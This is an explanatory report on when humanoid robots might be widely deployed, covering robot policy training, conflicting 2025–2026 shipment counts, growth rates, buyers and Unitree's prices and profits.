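# When will humanoid robots be widely deployed? Production counts, training data and robots driven by video models

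## What is a humanoid robot, and what would count as widespread deployment?

A humanoid robot has a human-like upper body and arms and stands on legs, though some counts include robots on wheeled bases. Laboratories have built humanoids for decades, but high prices kept them from being used elsewhere. NASA's Robonaut cost about $1.5 million in 2001. In the talk *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, Zhu, a roboticist at the University of Texas and Nvidia, said that the G1, a model from the Chinese company Unitree, cost about $50,000 by 2024. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, gives the G1's price as $13,500.

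A typical humanoid is the size of a small adult. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, drew on data for more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The average robot was 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg.

### Which robots count

Humanoid robots are hard to count because the definition isn't settled. *Humanoid Robots* (2025), an infographic from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), defines them as robots with a human-like appearance, "typically" two arms with hands, two legs, a torso and a head, that can work in a place designed for people without changes to the place. The IEEE group tried to write a more exact definition and gave up. Prather and Keller explain that requiring any single feature, such as legs, a head or a certain height, excludes machines that many people would call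 humanoid, while accepting "any human-like characteristic" includes almost everything. The group instead recommends sorting all robots by structure, behaviour and use, which is sensible for a safety standard but doesn't help much in interpreting sales figures.

People disagree about whether a robot on wheels counts as a humanoid. On a flat floor, a torso with two arms on a wheeled base can do much of what a walking robot can, and it does not topple when the power fails. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) treats wheeled robots as a category of humanoid and forecasts that their shipments will grow faster than those of full-size walking models.

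Counting small models makes a large difference to the totals. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ranked first in 2025, shipped about 5,200 humanoids that year, of which only 1,300 were full-size, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026). A rule that admitted only full-size robots would therefore exclude three quarters of its total. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, puts "advanced" models at 165–180 cm and 65–80 kg, and "entry-level" ones at 120–140 cm and 30–40 kg, about the build of a child. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* names AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 as the main small models. In some segments, a change in the size rule can move the numbers by more than a year's growth. The main market counts use the broad definition, which includes small models, so any comparison with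 them has to use it too.

### Why build a robot like a person

The usual argument for giving robots a human shape is that stairs, door handles, shelves and screwdrivers already suit a human body, so a general-purpose robot of that shape could use them as they are. The IFR says only that such a robot "could" have this advantage. Zhu also cites falling hardware prices, movements that people nearby can more easily predict, and training data. The internet has an enormous amount of video of people using their hands, and a robot with a similar body has a better chance of learning from it.

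A job can also include tasks that aren't obvious from its description. The roboticist who writes the newsletter General Robots recalls looking into security robots in 2011, until a guard explained that besides walking around he tested the doors, switched off the lights and unplugged the coffee machine. A patrol robot on wheels does the walking but not these other tasks.

However, most single jobs suit some other machine better. Rivière and Denain found that the humanoid shape is rarely the best for industrial tasks. Amazon picks stock with a fixed arm, and Boston Dynamics sells a wheeled box-unloader that appears to work faster than people. Legs also use more energy. General Robots gives order-of-magnitude figures of 500 watts for a humanoid and 50 for a wheeled robot, and the humanoid has less room for batteries. A walking robot that loses power also falls on whatever is beneath it.

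The human shape is worth paying for only if one robot moves among many tasks in places that nobody will rebuild for it. A buyer who uses a humanoid for one repetitive job is mostly paying for legs the job doesn't need. The case for humanoids therefore rests on general ability, which depends more on software than on shape.

### How a robot learns to clear a table

For example, *$\pi_0$* (2024) used clearing a table after a meal as a test. The robot had to put trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin. In the harder version, utensils lay on top of the trash and objects blocked one another.

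Most industrial robots work by what McCormick and Beard (2026), in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, call motion replay: an engineer saves a series of positions, and the arm repeats them. If someone moves a plate by ten centimetres, the gripper misses it. Beard runs Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, so he has a stake in the argument about humanoids, but this description of motion replay is fair.

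A robot that can cope with a moved plate needs a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Today the policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a short sequence of movements. One policy in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) produces 16 future actions at a time. Each action is seven numbers, which describe how the hand's position and orientation change and what the gripper does. That makes 112 numbers per sequence for one arm with a simple gripper, and two arms with fingers need more.

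The standard way to train a policy is imitation. A person first steers the robot through the task remotely (teleoperation), using a device such as a virtual-reality headset or a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. The recordings form a dataset that pairs camera images and joint positions with the actions that followed, as *ACG* (2025) describes. Training then adjusts the network until, given the same images, it produces roughly the movements the person commanded.

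Such recordings are action data, which means they include the movements as well as the view. A phone video of someone clearing a table is not action data, because it shows the plate moving but contains no joint angles, motor commands or grip force. Much of the disagreement about when humanoids will be useful is about how much this missing information matters.

Developers rarely start from an empty network. A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model that has already trained on images and text, so that it can tell a fork from a napkin and connect "put the dishes in the bin" with the right objects. Further training teaches it to output robot movements. The weakness, according to *DSWAM* (2026), is that most such policies map directly from view and instruction to action, and get only indirect training in how the scene will change as a result. (World action models, which predict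 future video together with the robot's actions, are an attempt to fix this.)

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes two further problems with imitation. The first is that errors compound. A slightly bad grip leaves the plate at an angle that no demonstration contained, which makes the next movement worse, and the errors grow until the robot drops the plate. The second is that imitation at best matches the demonstrations, so a policy that copies a slow, careful teleoperator will be slow and careful.

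Reinforcement learning is the way past that ceiling. The robot attempts the task, the outcome determines a reward, and training makes the actions that led to better outcomes more likely. Applied to the table, the method of Amin and colleagues would go like this. The robot clears tables while people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to estimate from the camera view how near the task is to completion, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 is a cleared table. Each action then gets a score, its advantage:

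$$A = (r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}) + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $o$ is what the robot senses. The score measures how much better or worse the next $N$ steps went than the value function predicted. Dropping a plate would give a low score, and a quick, clean grasp would give a high one. Finally, the policy trains on all the attempts, with a label that marks which actions scored well. In use, the label stays set to "good". The experiments involved laundry, cardboard boxes and espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

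### Capacity, production, shipments, fleet and work

News about humanoids mixes up five quantities, and the differences between them can be enormous.

Factory capacity is the number of robots a plant could build in a year if everything went to plan. Agility Robotics has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab plant, but *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts its current output at 150 to 500. In July 2026, Tesla told investors that it was still installing its first production lines for its Optimus humanoid and gave no count of robots built, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

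Production is the number of robots built, including those the maker keeps. Shipments are robots sent to buyers in a given period, though counting rules vary. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China counts only external sales and leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for internal use, according to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Under that rule, a carmaker that builds a thousand humanoids for its own plants adds a thousand to production and nothing to shipments.

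The fleet is all the robots in working order at a given time. Installation figures, such as the 16,000 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, come closer to measuring it. But they count the robots added each year, and nobody subtracts those that have broken or been put in storage.

The last measure is the number of robots doing paid work without a human steering them, which is what most people picture when they hear the other four numbers. Rivière and Denain's test is whether a system perceives, decides and acts without human control, which excludes scripted and teleoperated machines. This number is much smaller. IDC found that over 85% of the 18,000 or more humanoids shipped in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. A robot in a data-collection centre may be busy all day, but if a person is steering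 it, it is producing training data, not replacing a worker.

### Three thresholds

"Widespread" could reasonably refer to sales, robots in use or work done, so each needs a threshold. The sales threshold is one million humanoids shipped in a year. That is up to twenty times the more than 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026, as reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. The threshold for robots in use is ten million humanoids in working order at once. The work threshold is robots of any shape doing a tenth of paid physical work.

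These could be many years apart. If shipments hold steady, the fleet levels off at yearly shipments multiplied by the robots' working life. General Robots assumes a working life of three years, so shipping a million robots a year would sustain a fleet of three million. Keeping ten million in service would require shipping about 3.3 million a year.

The work threshold is probably even further off. Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do physical work. A conservative assumption is that this work adds up to one billion full-time jobs. A robot that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, at a third of human speed does about as much as 1.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Ten million of these robots would do just over 1% of the work, and doing a tenth of it would take about 86 million.

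The milestones may also come in a different order. A craze for small dancing robots could push shipments past a million while the robots did almost no work. Or robot arms and wheeled machines could take on a tenth of physical work with few humanoids involved.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Deployment depends on what the robots can do, how many can be manufactured, and how their cost compares with that of human labour. Ability depends partly on hardware, because even a perfect control policy can't detect touch without adequate sensors. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* cites about 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand, against 94 sensors in one of Unitree's. Manufacturing matters because each additional robot needs motors, gearboxes and assembly-line capacity, whereas a new policy can be installed on every existing robot within a day.

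Cost needs a formula, because a robot's price on its own says little. What an employer compares with a wage is the cost of getting one human-hour of work done:

$$\text{cost per human-hour of work} = \frac{P/H + U + S}{v}$$

$P$ is the price, $H$ is the number of hours the robot works over its life, $U$ is upkeep per hour, $S$ is supervision per hour, and $v$ is the robot's speed relative to a person's. A robot that takes three times as long as a person has $v = 1/3$.

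This example is only an illustration, using inputs that General Robots guessed at around 2024. A $60,000 robot that works one eight-hour shift, six days a week, for three years works 7,488 hours, so the machine costs $8.01 an hour. Repairs and downtime at $4,000 a year add $1.60, and supervision at $2,000 a year adds $0.80, for a total of $10.42 an hour, compared with $30 for a worker. If the robot works at one third of the worker's speed, the same work costs $31.25. If it also stands idle 15% of the time because it cannot switch to other tasks as a person would, the cost rises to nearly $37.

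IDTechEx's *Humanoid Robots Show ROI, but Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026) gives an average selling price of $114,700 in 2024 and forecasts about $37,000 by 2030. With the other inputs unchanged and no idle time, that drop in price would lower the cost from roughly $53, which is above the $30 wage, to roughly $22, which is below it.

But speed and working hours matter as much, and optimistic estimates tend to rely on favorable assumptions about them. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* estimates about 25 cents an hour for a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years, before electricity and maintenance. Adding the $6,000 a year for upkeep and supervision and the one-third speed from the example above raises this to about $3, which would still undercut almost any wage in a rich country. But that figure still assumes 22 hours of work a day, while current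 models last two to eight hours on a charge and, according to Roland Berger, advanced robotic hands wear out in under a year of volume use.

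## How many humanoid robots are being made?

Makers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they shipped at least 19,000, or more than 40,000 by one count. The twofold gap between these counts for 2026 also makes the growth rate uncertain, and most forecasts start from that rate.

### The counts

The lowest total for 2025 is from the research firm Omdia, which TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported. The highest is from IDC, which CGTN reported. The totals from Counterpoint Research, which counted installations, and from Denain and Rivière, who estimated production, are in between. The four totals are within 40% of one another, even though they measure three different things.

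There are five counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026, three from research firms and two from Chinese industry bodies. The research firms are Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint Research (2026) and IDC. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's figures, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) summarises IDC's. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports the count by the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. The highest count, by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, appears in Tao and Zhang's news story *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

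Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported on 4 December in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

| Period | Who counted | Robots | What the number covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | shipments, world | TechNode |
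| 2025 | Counterpoint | about 16,000 | installations, world | Counterpoint Research |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | about 16,000 | production, world | Denain and Rivière |
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | shipments, world | CGTN |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | shipments, world | TechRepublic |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | shipments, world | Counterpoint Research |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | shipments, world | Koetsier |
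| Jan–Jun 2026 | Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | shipments, Chinese makers | ChinaTechNews |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | shipments, China | Tao and Zhang |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Counterpoint | over 16,000 | shipments, world | ПРАЙМ |

The two Chinese bodies' figures cover only China, so the gap is slightly wider than the table suggests. The Committee puts China's share of the global total at 97%, which implies about 41,000 robots worldwide, or 2.2 times Smart Analytics Global's figure.

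By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026. In August the firm had forecast a little over 50,000 for the whole year. That forecast now looks low, because makers would reach it by shipping about 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

### Why counts of the same half-year differ twofold

The three research firms disagree mostly about the smaller makers. All three put AgiBot first and Unitree second, and their figures for those two companies are fairly close. Subtracting them from each total leaves very different remainders. (For Counterpoint, the table below uses a total of 22,500, because AgiBot's 9,700 robots made up 43.1% of it.)

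| Jan–Jun 2026 | AgiBot and Unitree | All other makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 14,300 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 16,700 | 5,800 | 22,500 |
| IDC | 13,600 | 11,400 | 25,000 |

IDC reports the highest total but the lowest figure for the two leading companies. It counted about twice as many robots from all other companies as Counterpoint did.

The same subtraction from the Committee's world total of 41,000 leaves more than 24,000 robots for the other makers, even with Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot and Unitree. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so they could account for the remainder by making about 170 robots each. But Counterpoint's fifth-placed company, Leju, shipped only 650, so many companies would have to be not far behind it. More likely,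 the missing robots are of kinds that some counters include and others leave out.

Small, cheap models are the most likely reason the counts differ. IDC found that humanoids for children's education and companionship had begun to reach households through online shops in the first half of 2026, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). IDC's count includes such consumer models, since its 2026 definitions divide humanoids into consumer and commercial as well as by size. Counterpoint Research gives the example of Bumi, from the Chinese company Noetix, which costs less than $1,600 and is designed for conversation and agility, not work. A few popular products like this could add thousands of robots to one count and none to another. It is an inference that consumer models explain IDC's large remainder, and a guess that the industry bodies count even more toy-like machines.

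The ranking of companies that make full-size humanoid robots can depend on how "full-size" is defined. IDC's report on 2025 sets the threshold at 1.5 metres and puts AgiBot first with 1,300 robots, according to 张's *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker of factory humanoids, also claims first place, with 1,079, and both claims may be true because UBTECH uses a different definition. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* explains that this definition requires a height above 1.6 metres and excludes toys and remote-controlled robots. UBTECH says it was the only company in the world to deliver more than 1,000 robots that meet it.

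Whether a firm counts wheeled robots probably explains less of the difference. Two-legged models brought in 66.3% of humanoid revenue in IDC's data for 2025, according to IT Brief UK, and the rest presumably came from wheeled ones. Counterpoint's third-placed maker, Galbot, sells a two-armed machine on wheels. Forbes pointed out that Smart Analytics Global ranks the same five companies in the same order as Counterpoint, so it presumably counts wheeled models too. If all three firms include wheeled models, that choice can't account for much of the difference among their counts. The industry bodies might use a broader rule, perhaps one that includes any arm on a mobile base, but nobody outside them knows.

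Confusing production with shipments would also inflate a total slightly. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to its listing prospectus (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The figures differ partly because some buyers had yet to accept their robots by the end of the year, and the widest gap is under 10%. AgiBot told Global Times that it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, and outside counts of its shipments from January 2025 to that month add up to about 19,500.

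Capacity and orders differ from the number of robots made. UBTECH ended 2025 able to build more than 6,000 robots a year, having sold 1,079. Adding up capacities instead of robots made would give a total several times too high, but there is no evidence that either industry body did this.

Outside estimates of how many robots a company ships can be wrong. Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025, about a quarter fewer than Unitree's prospectus shows. IDC ranked Unitree behind AgiBot, which had 5,200, on the same day that Unitree announced it had shipped over 5,500. By June 2026 Omdia's figure for Unitree had risen above 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Unitree is one of the best-documented companies in the industry because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. Most other makers have published nothing comparable, so an error of a quarter in either direction would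 be hard to catch.

The Committee of 100 presented its count at the World Robot Conference, a trade show in Beijing, as evidence that humanoids had moved from small trials to routine use. A body that promotes an industry has a reason to prefer a broad definition, and research firms also have an interest because they sell more reports when a market is booming. These motives don't show that the counts are wrong. However, 廖 notes that the Committee did not disclose how it counted, and neither did an earlier report that put China's shipments for all of 2025 at 14,400.

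That earlier figure came with a Chinese share of 84.7%, which implies about 17,000 robots worldwide, well within the range the research firms found for 2025. The big disagreement is therefore new. Either the definitions widened in 2026, or makers that the research firms don't follow closely shipped a great many robots within six months. Until the industry bodies publish their methods, 19,000 to 25,000 is the more useful range for the half-year.

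### Who makes them

Two companies shipped most of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026 and well over half in 2025. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the research firms and the companies. The numbers in its last column are approximate because they are Counterpoint's market shares multiplied by 16,000.

| Maker | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 5,200 | 8,400–9,700 | 4,600 |
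| Unitree | 4,200–5,511 | 5,000–7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Galbot | 400–1,000 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Leju | 500–800 | 650 | under 800 |
| Booster Robotics | no figure | under 650 | 850 |

UBTECH shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and then, if Counterpoint Research's share is right, about 3,200 in the third quarter. That is roughly double the quarterly capacity it reported at the end of 2025. UBTECH may have expanded its plants or delivered robots it had already built. The number may also include smaller models, since Counterpoint mentions a new UBTECH brand for companionship and education at home. AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots in the third quarter than in an average quarter of the first half.

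American companies made very few humanoids in 2025, though the exact counts differ. Omdia put Figure AI and Tesla at "a few hundred or less" each, in Fortune's words. IDC put Figure, Agility Robotics and Apptronik in the tens and described Tesla's robot as still in internal testing, according to IT Brief UK. A ranking by the website Visual Capitalist, which Jason reposted in *Who’s actually shipping humanoid robots?*, lists 150 each for Figure, Agility and Tesla. The identical round numbers suggest that these are estimates rather than counts.

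Counterpoint Research estimates that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of the 16,000 robots installed in 2025, or almost 800, which is far more than other estimates. Its count probably includes robots that Tesla built for its own use, which shipment counts leave out, though Counterpoint doesn't say so. Even 800 would be less than a sixth of AgiBot's total.

### China's share

Reports give China anything from 78% to 97% of the market. Much of that range depends on whether they count robots made by Chinese companies or robots bought by Chinese customers. For the first half of 2026, IDC found that Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide and that Chinese customers bought 77.9%. Smart Analytics Global's figures are over 97% made and over 85% bought.

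News stories often confuse the number of robots sold in China with the number shipped by Chinese companies. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reported that China "shipped" more than 19,000 robots, but in IDC's data that is the number sold in China. Chinese companies shipped nearly 24,000, so at least 4,000 or so went to buyers abroad.

It is harder to tell whether China's lead is growing. Tao and Zhang describe the 97% in the Committee's report as a rise, and the 2025 figures of about 85% from Barclays and the earlier Chinese report seem to support this. But IDC puts Chinese makers' share at 95% in both periods. Comparing figures from one source is more reliable than comparing reports with different methods, so Chinese companies were probably already this dominant. Exports may get harder. TechRepublic notes that recent US rules generally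 block new foreign-made robots from getting the authorization they need for import or sale, although models that already have it can stay on the market.

### How fast the number doubles

If a quantity doubles every $T$ months, it grows in a year by a factor of $g = 2^{12/T}$. Solving for $T$ gives the doubling time:

$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g}$$

Smart Analytics Global counted about 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode, and 19,100 in the first half of 2026. That is growth by a factor of 3.75, or a doubling every 6.3 months. Counterpoint's rise of nearly 300% is a factor of almost 4, or a doubling about every 6 months. IDC's rise of 432% is a factor of 5.32 (the original 100% plus 432%), or a doubling every 5 months.

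These differences are less certain than the decimals suggest. IDC's growth rate implies that it counted about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, while Counterpoint must have counted about 5,500. So IDC has both the lowest starting count and the highest final count. If IDC had started from Counterpoint's 5,500, its doubling time would be 5.5 months, so a difference of 800 robots in early 2025 accounts for half of the gap between the two firms.

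IDC's prices also look odd. Revenue per robot fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later, according to Koetsier. But IDC's original figures for all of 2025, $440 million and 18,000 robots, work out at about $24,000 each. For both to be right, the average must have dropped to about $20,000 in the second half of 2025, then risen by half to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. A rush of small robots late in 2025 could explain the mismatch, as could an unannounced revision of the 2025 figures, since IDC changed its categories for 2026. Five months is therefore best read as the fast end of a range.

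The range affects how soon shipments reach the first threshold, a million humanoids in a year. Going from 50,000 a year to a million takes 4.3 doublings, which is 22 months if shipments double every 5 months and 27 months if they double every 6.3.

The third quarter of 2026 hints at a slower pace. Counterpoint's average quarter in the first half was about 11,000 robots, and the third quarter was about 16,000. The midpoint of the first half is the end of March and the midpoint of the third quarter is the middle of August, 4.5 months later. The formula, with 4.5 in place of 12, gives

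$$T = \frac{4.5 \ln 2}{\ln(16{,}000 / 11{,}000)} \approx 8.3 \text{ months}$$

At that rate the twentyfold increase would take three years.

This is weak evidence of a slowdown. The totals are rounded down to the nearest thousand ("over 22,000", "over 16,000"), and the true values could put the doubling time anywhere from about 7 to over 9 months. A six-month doubling would have required about 18,500 robots in the quarter, which is more than rounding alone can explain. But deliveries are also uneven. UBTECH alone supplied more than half of the increase over the first half's quarterly average. If a single order for 1,000 robots had been delivered in October instead of September, the same calculation would have given a doubling time of 10 months instead of 8.

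Seasonal effects also distort quarterly comparisons. The Lunar New Year holiday closes Chinese factories for a week or more early in the year, which lowers first-half output and makes the third quarter look stronger. Companies tend to rush deliveries before the end of the year, and if humanoid makers do the same, the third quarter will look weak next to the fourth.

Comparing the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025 would remove most of this. Counterpoint's figures imply about 10,500 robots in the second half of 2025. If 40% to 50% of them shipped in the third quarter, the year-on-year doubling time is between 6 and 7.5 months, which is consistent with a mild slowdown or none.

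Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, but they call this regime "probably anomalous", mainly because the base was so small. A couple of ambitious companies can raise production from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, but raising it from 500,000 to a million takes an industry. IDC's growth rate for 2025 implies that only about 3,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2024, fewer than Unitree alone shipped in 2025.

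Their second argument is that most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity, so those purchases are weak evidence of how many robots employers would buy to do work.

Other kinds of robots give some idea of how humanoid production might grow later. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and production doubles every 10 months. They make 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners, and production doubles every three and a half years. Production of industrial arms, the oldest category, doubles about every eight years. Denain and Rivière consider four-legged robots a more reliable guide than humanoids because customers buy them for inspection and security work and their production started from larger numbers.

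They accept that the humanoid trend could continue if the robots become useful, because makers would then have more reason to invest in automated production lines and cheaper supply chains. So far, demand hasn't required that investment. Still, in their own scenario the doubling time lengthens to about 9 months by the end of 2027. At the four-legged robots' doubling time of 10 months, humanoid production would take about three and a half years to grow from 50,000 a year to a million.

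## Who buys humanoid robots, and what work do the robots do?

Entertainment companies, laboratories and data-collection centres buy most humanoid robots. Factories and warehouses took fewer than one in five of those shipped in the first half of 2026, mostly for trials.

### What buyers use them for

The table shows Counterpoint Research's breakdowns of shipments in 2026 and revenue in 2025. The revenue shares are from its *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026). The last column is the 2026 shares multiplied by 22,500 robots. "Data production" is mostly teleoperation to record training examples.

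| Use | Share of revenue, 2025 | Share of shipments, Jan–Jun 2026 | Robots, Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows, data production and research | 48% | just over 60% | about 14,000 |
| Service and guidance | 15% | about 19% | about 4,300 |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 6% | 5% | about 1,100 |

Counterpoint found that manufacturing and logistics both increased their shares of shipments. Manufacturing's share appears to fall between the two columns, but one column measures revenue and the other measures shipments. Factory robots tend to be full-size and expensive, so they make up more of the revenue than of the shipments.

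Smart Analytics Global's breakdown of the same half-year seems to contradict Counterpoint's. TechRepublic reports that the firm put "industrial and commercial" uses above 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. In Counterpoint's data, service, manufacturing and logistics total only 37%.

Different categories can explain the conflict. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots, of which Unitree made 5,900. Other makers shipped the remaining 13,200, or 69%. To put more than 70% in its "industrial and commercial" category, the firm must have included all of those and a few of Unitree's, or fewer of those and more of Unitree's. But many of AgiBot's small robots go to companies that rent them out for shows, and several data-collection centres use Leju's. The category must therefore include some robots that dance or record training data, probably because a business owns them. The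 70% is best read as the share of robots bought by businesses, and Counterpoint's figures as shares of robots by task.

Counterpoint's figures are similar to IDC's. IDC's figure for shows, education, data collection and guided tours was over 85% in 2025, and Counterpoint's categories for shows, data, research and service total about 80% for early 2026.

State-owned companies are also important buyers in China. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley finding that these companies placed many of the country's 2025 orders, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million). The robots were for places such as power plants and data centres, or for entertainment. The government's five-year plan promotes humanoids, so a state-owned company may have reasons to buy one besides the work the robot does.

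Robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops accounted for most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint findings reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) adds that AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTECH supplied more than half of the quarter's increase, and its sales rose because of a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors.

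It is hard to say how much of this is work. A photograph in Global Times shows an AgiBot robot demonstrating a tea ceremony at a Chimelong park, which could as easily count as a show. The pharmacies that Galbot runs with the delivery company Meituan are a better example of work, because the robots run shops that have no staff. That project has moved from a pilot to regular operation. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi told reporters that most projects in factories and warehouses are still experimental.

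### Unitree's customers, prices and profits

Unitree's accounts are the most detailed source on what customers pay. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that humanoids brought in 868 million yuan in 2025, just over half of the company's revenue. Unitree booked 5,215 humanoid sales, so they averaged about 166,000 yuan each. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports nearly the same average, 167,600 yuan (about $25,000), for the first nine months of the year.

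Research and education supplied 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* names universities and research institutes as the main customers. Technology companies also buy the robots for research. Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds of Unitree's G1 humanoids, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), a bullish study for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Commercial customers are a growing group, but most of them seem to want the robots to dance, as an interviewer pointed out in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, a podcast with two of the study's authors.

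The average price was 593,400 yuan in 2023, so it fell by 72% in two years. Gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct cost of making the robot, fell from 87.67% to 63.18%, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. These figures imply that the direct cost per robot fell only 16%, from about 73,000 yuan to about 62,000, so nearly all of the price cut came from a smaller markup. The 2023 baseline is unreliable, though, because Unitree's humanoid revenue that year implies sales of only about five robots, and they were a larger model than the G1.

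Prices still have room to fall. Knuhtsen and colleagues itemized a G1's parts, checked prices with suppliers, and estimated that the parts cost $8,976, close to the 62,000 yuan implied by the accounts. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* puts UBTECH's gross margin at about 30%. At that margin, Unitree's average humanoid would sell for about 88,000 yuan, or $13,000.

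Unitree may already be cutting prices that far. Its revenue from all products was 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, when it shipped 5,000 to 7,000 humanoids. If humanoids still brought in half of that revenue, they sold for an average of 82,000 to 115,000 yuan.

Unitree's growth has slowed as well. Revenue rose 68% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 333% a year earlier, and profit fell by more than half, partly because of higher research spending, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026). Over the first nine months, revenue rose 56%. Global Times reports that net profit rose 271%, to 387 million yuan, but the comparison is misleading because a one-off charge of 349 million yuan for employee shares, linked to a transaction in June 2025, lowered the 2025 figure. Unitree disclosed the charge in its listing prospectus,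 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026). Without it, and ignoring tax, profit in the first nine months of 2025 would have been about 453 million yuan, so underlying profit has probably fallen.

Unitree also told investors that demand from short-term uses such as robot rental might weaken, and that this could start a price war among makers. Counterpoint Research considers rental a key business model for live performances and automated shops, so many makers face the same risk.

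### Moving boxes in warehouses

Videos of dancing robots are a poor guide to how well the robots can work. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer could, "which is not true" (*The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, 2026).

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went into industrial pilots or deployments in 2025, less than 5% of the company's shipments. One company has 30 G1s at work, and several have five or six. The robots carry boxes, usually with loads under 3–5 kg, and sometimes the boxes are empty. People control most of the robots remotely.

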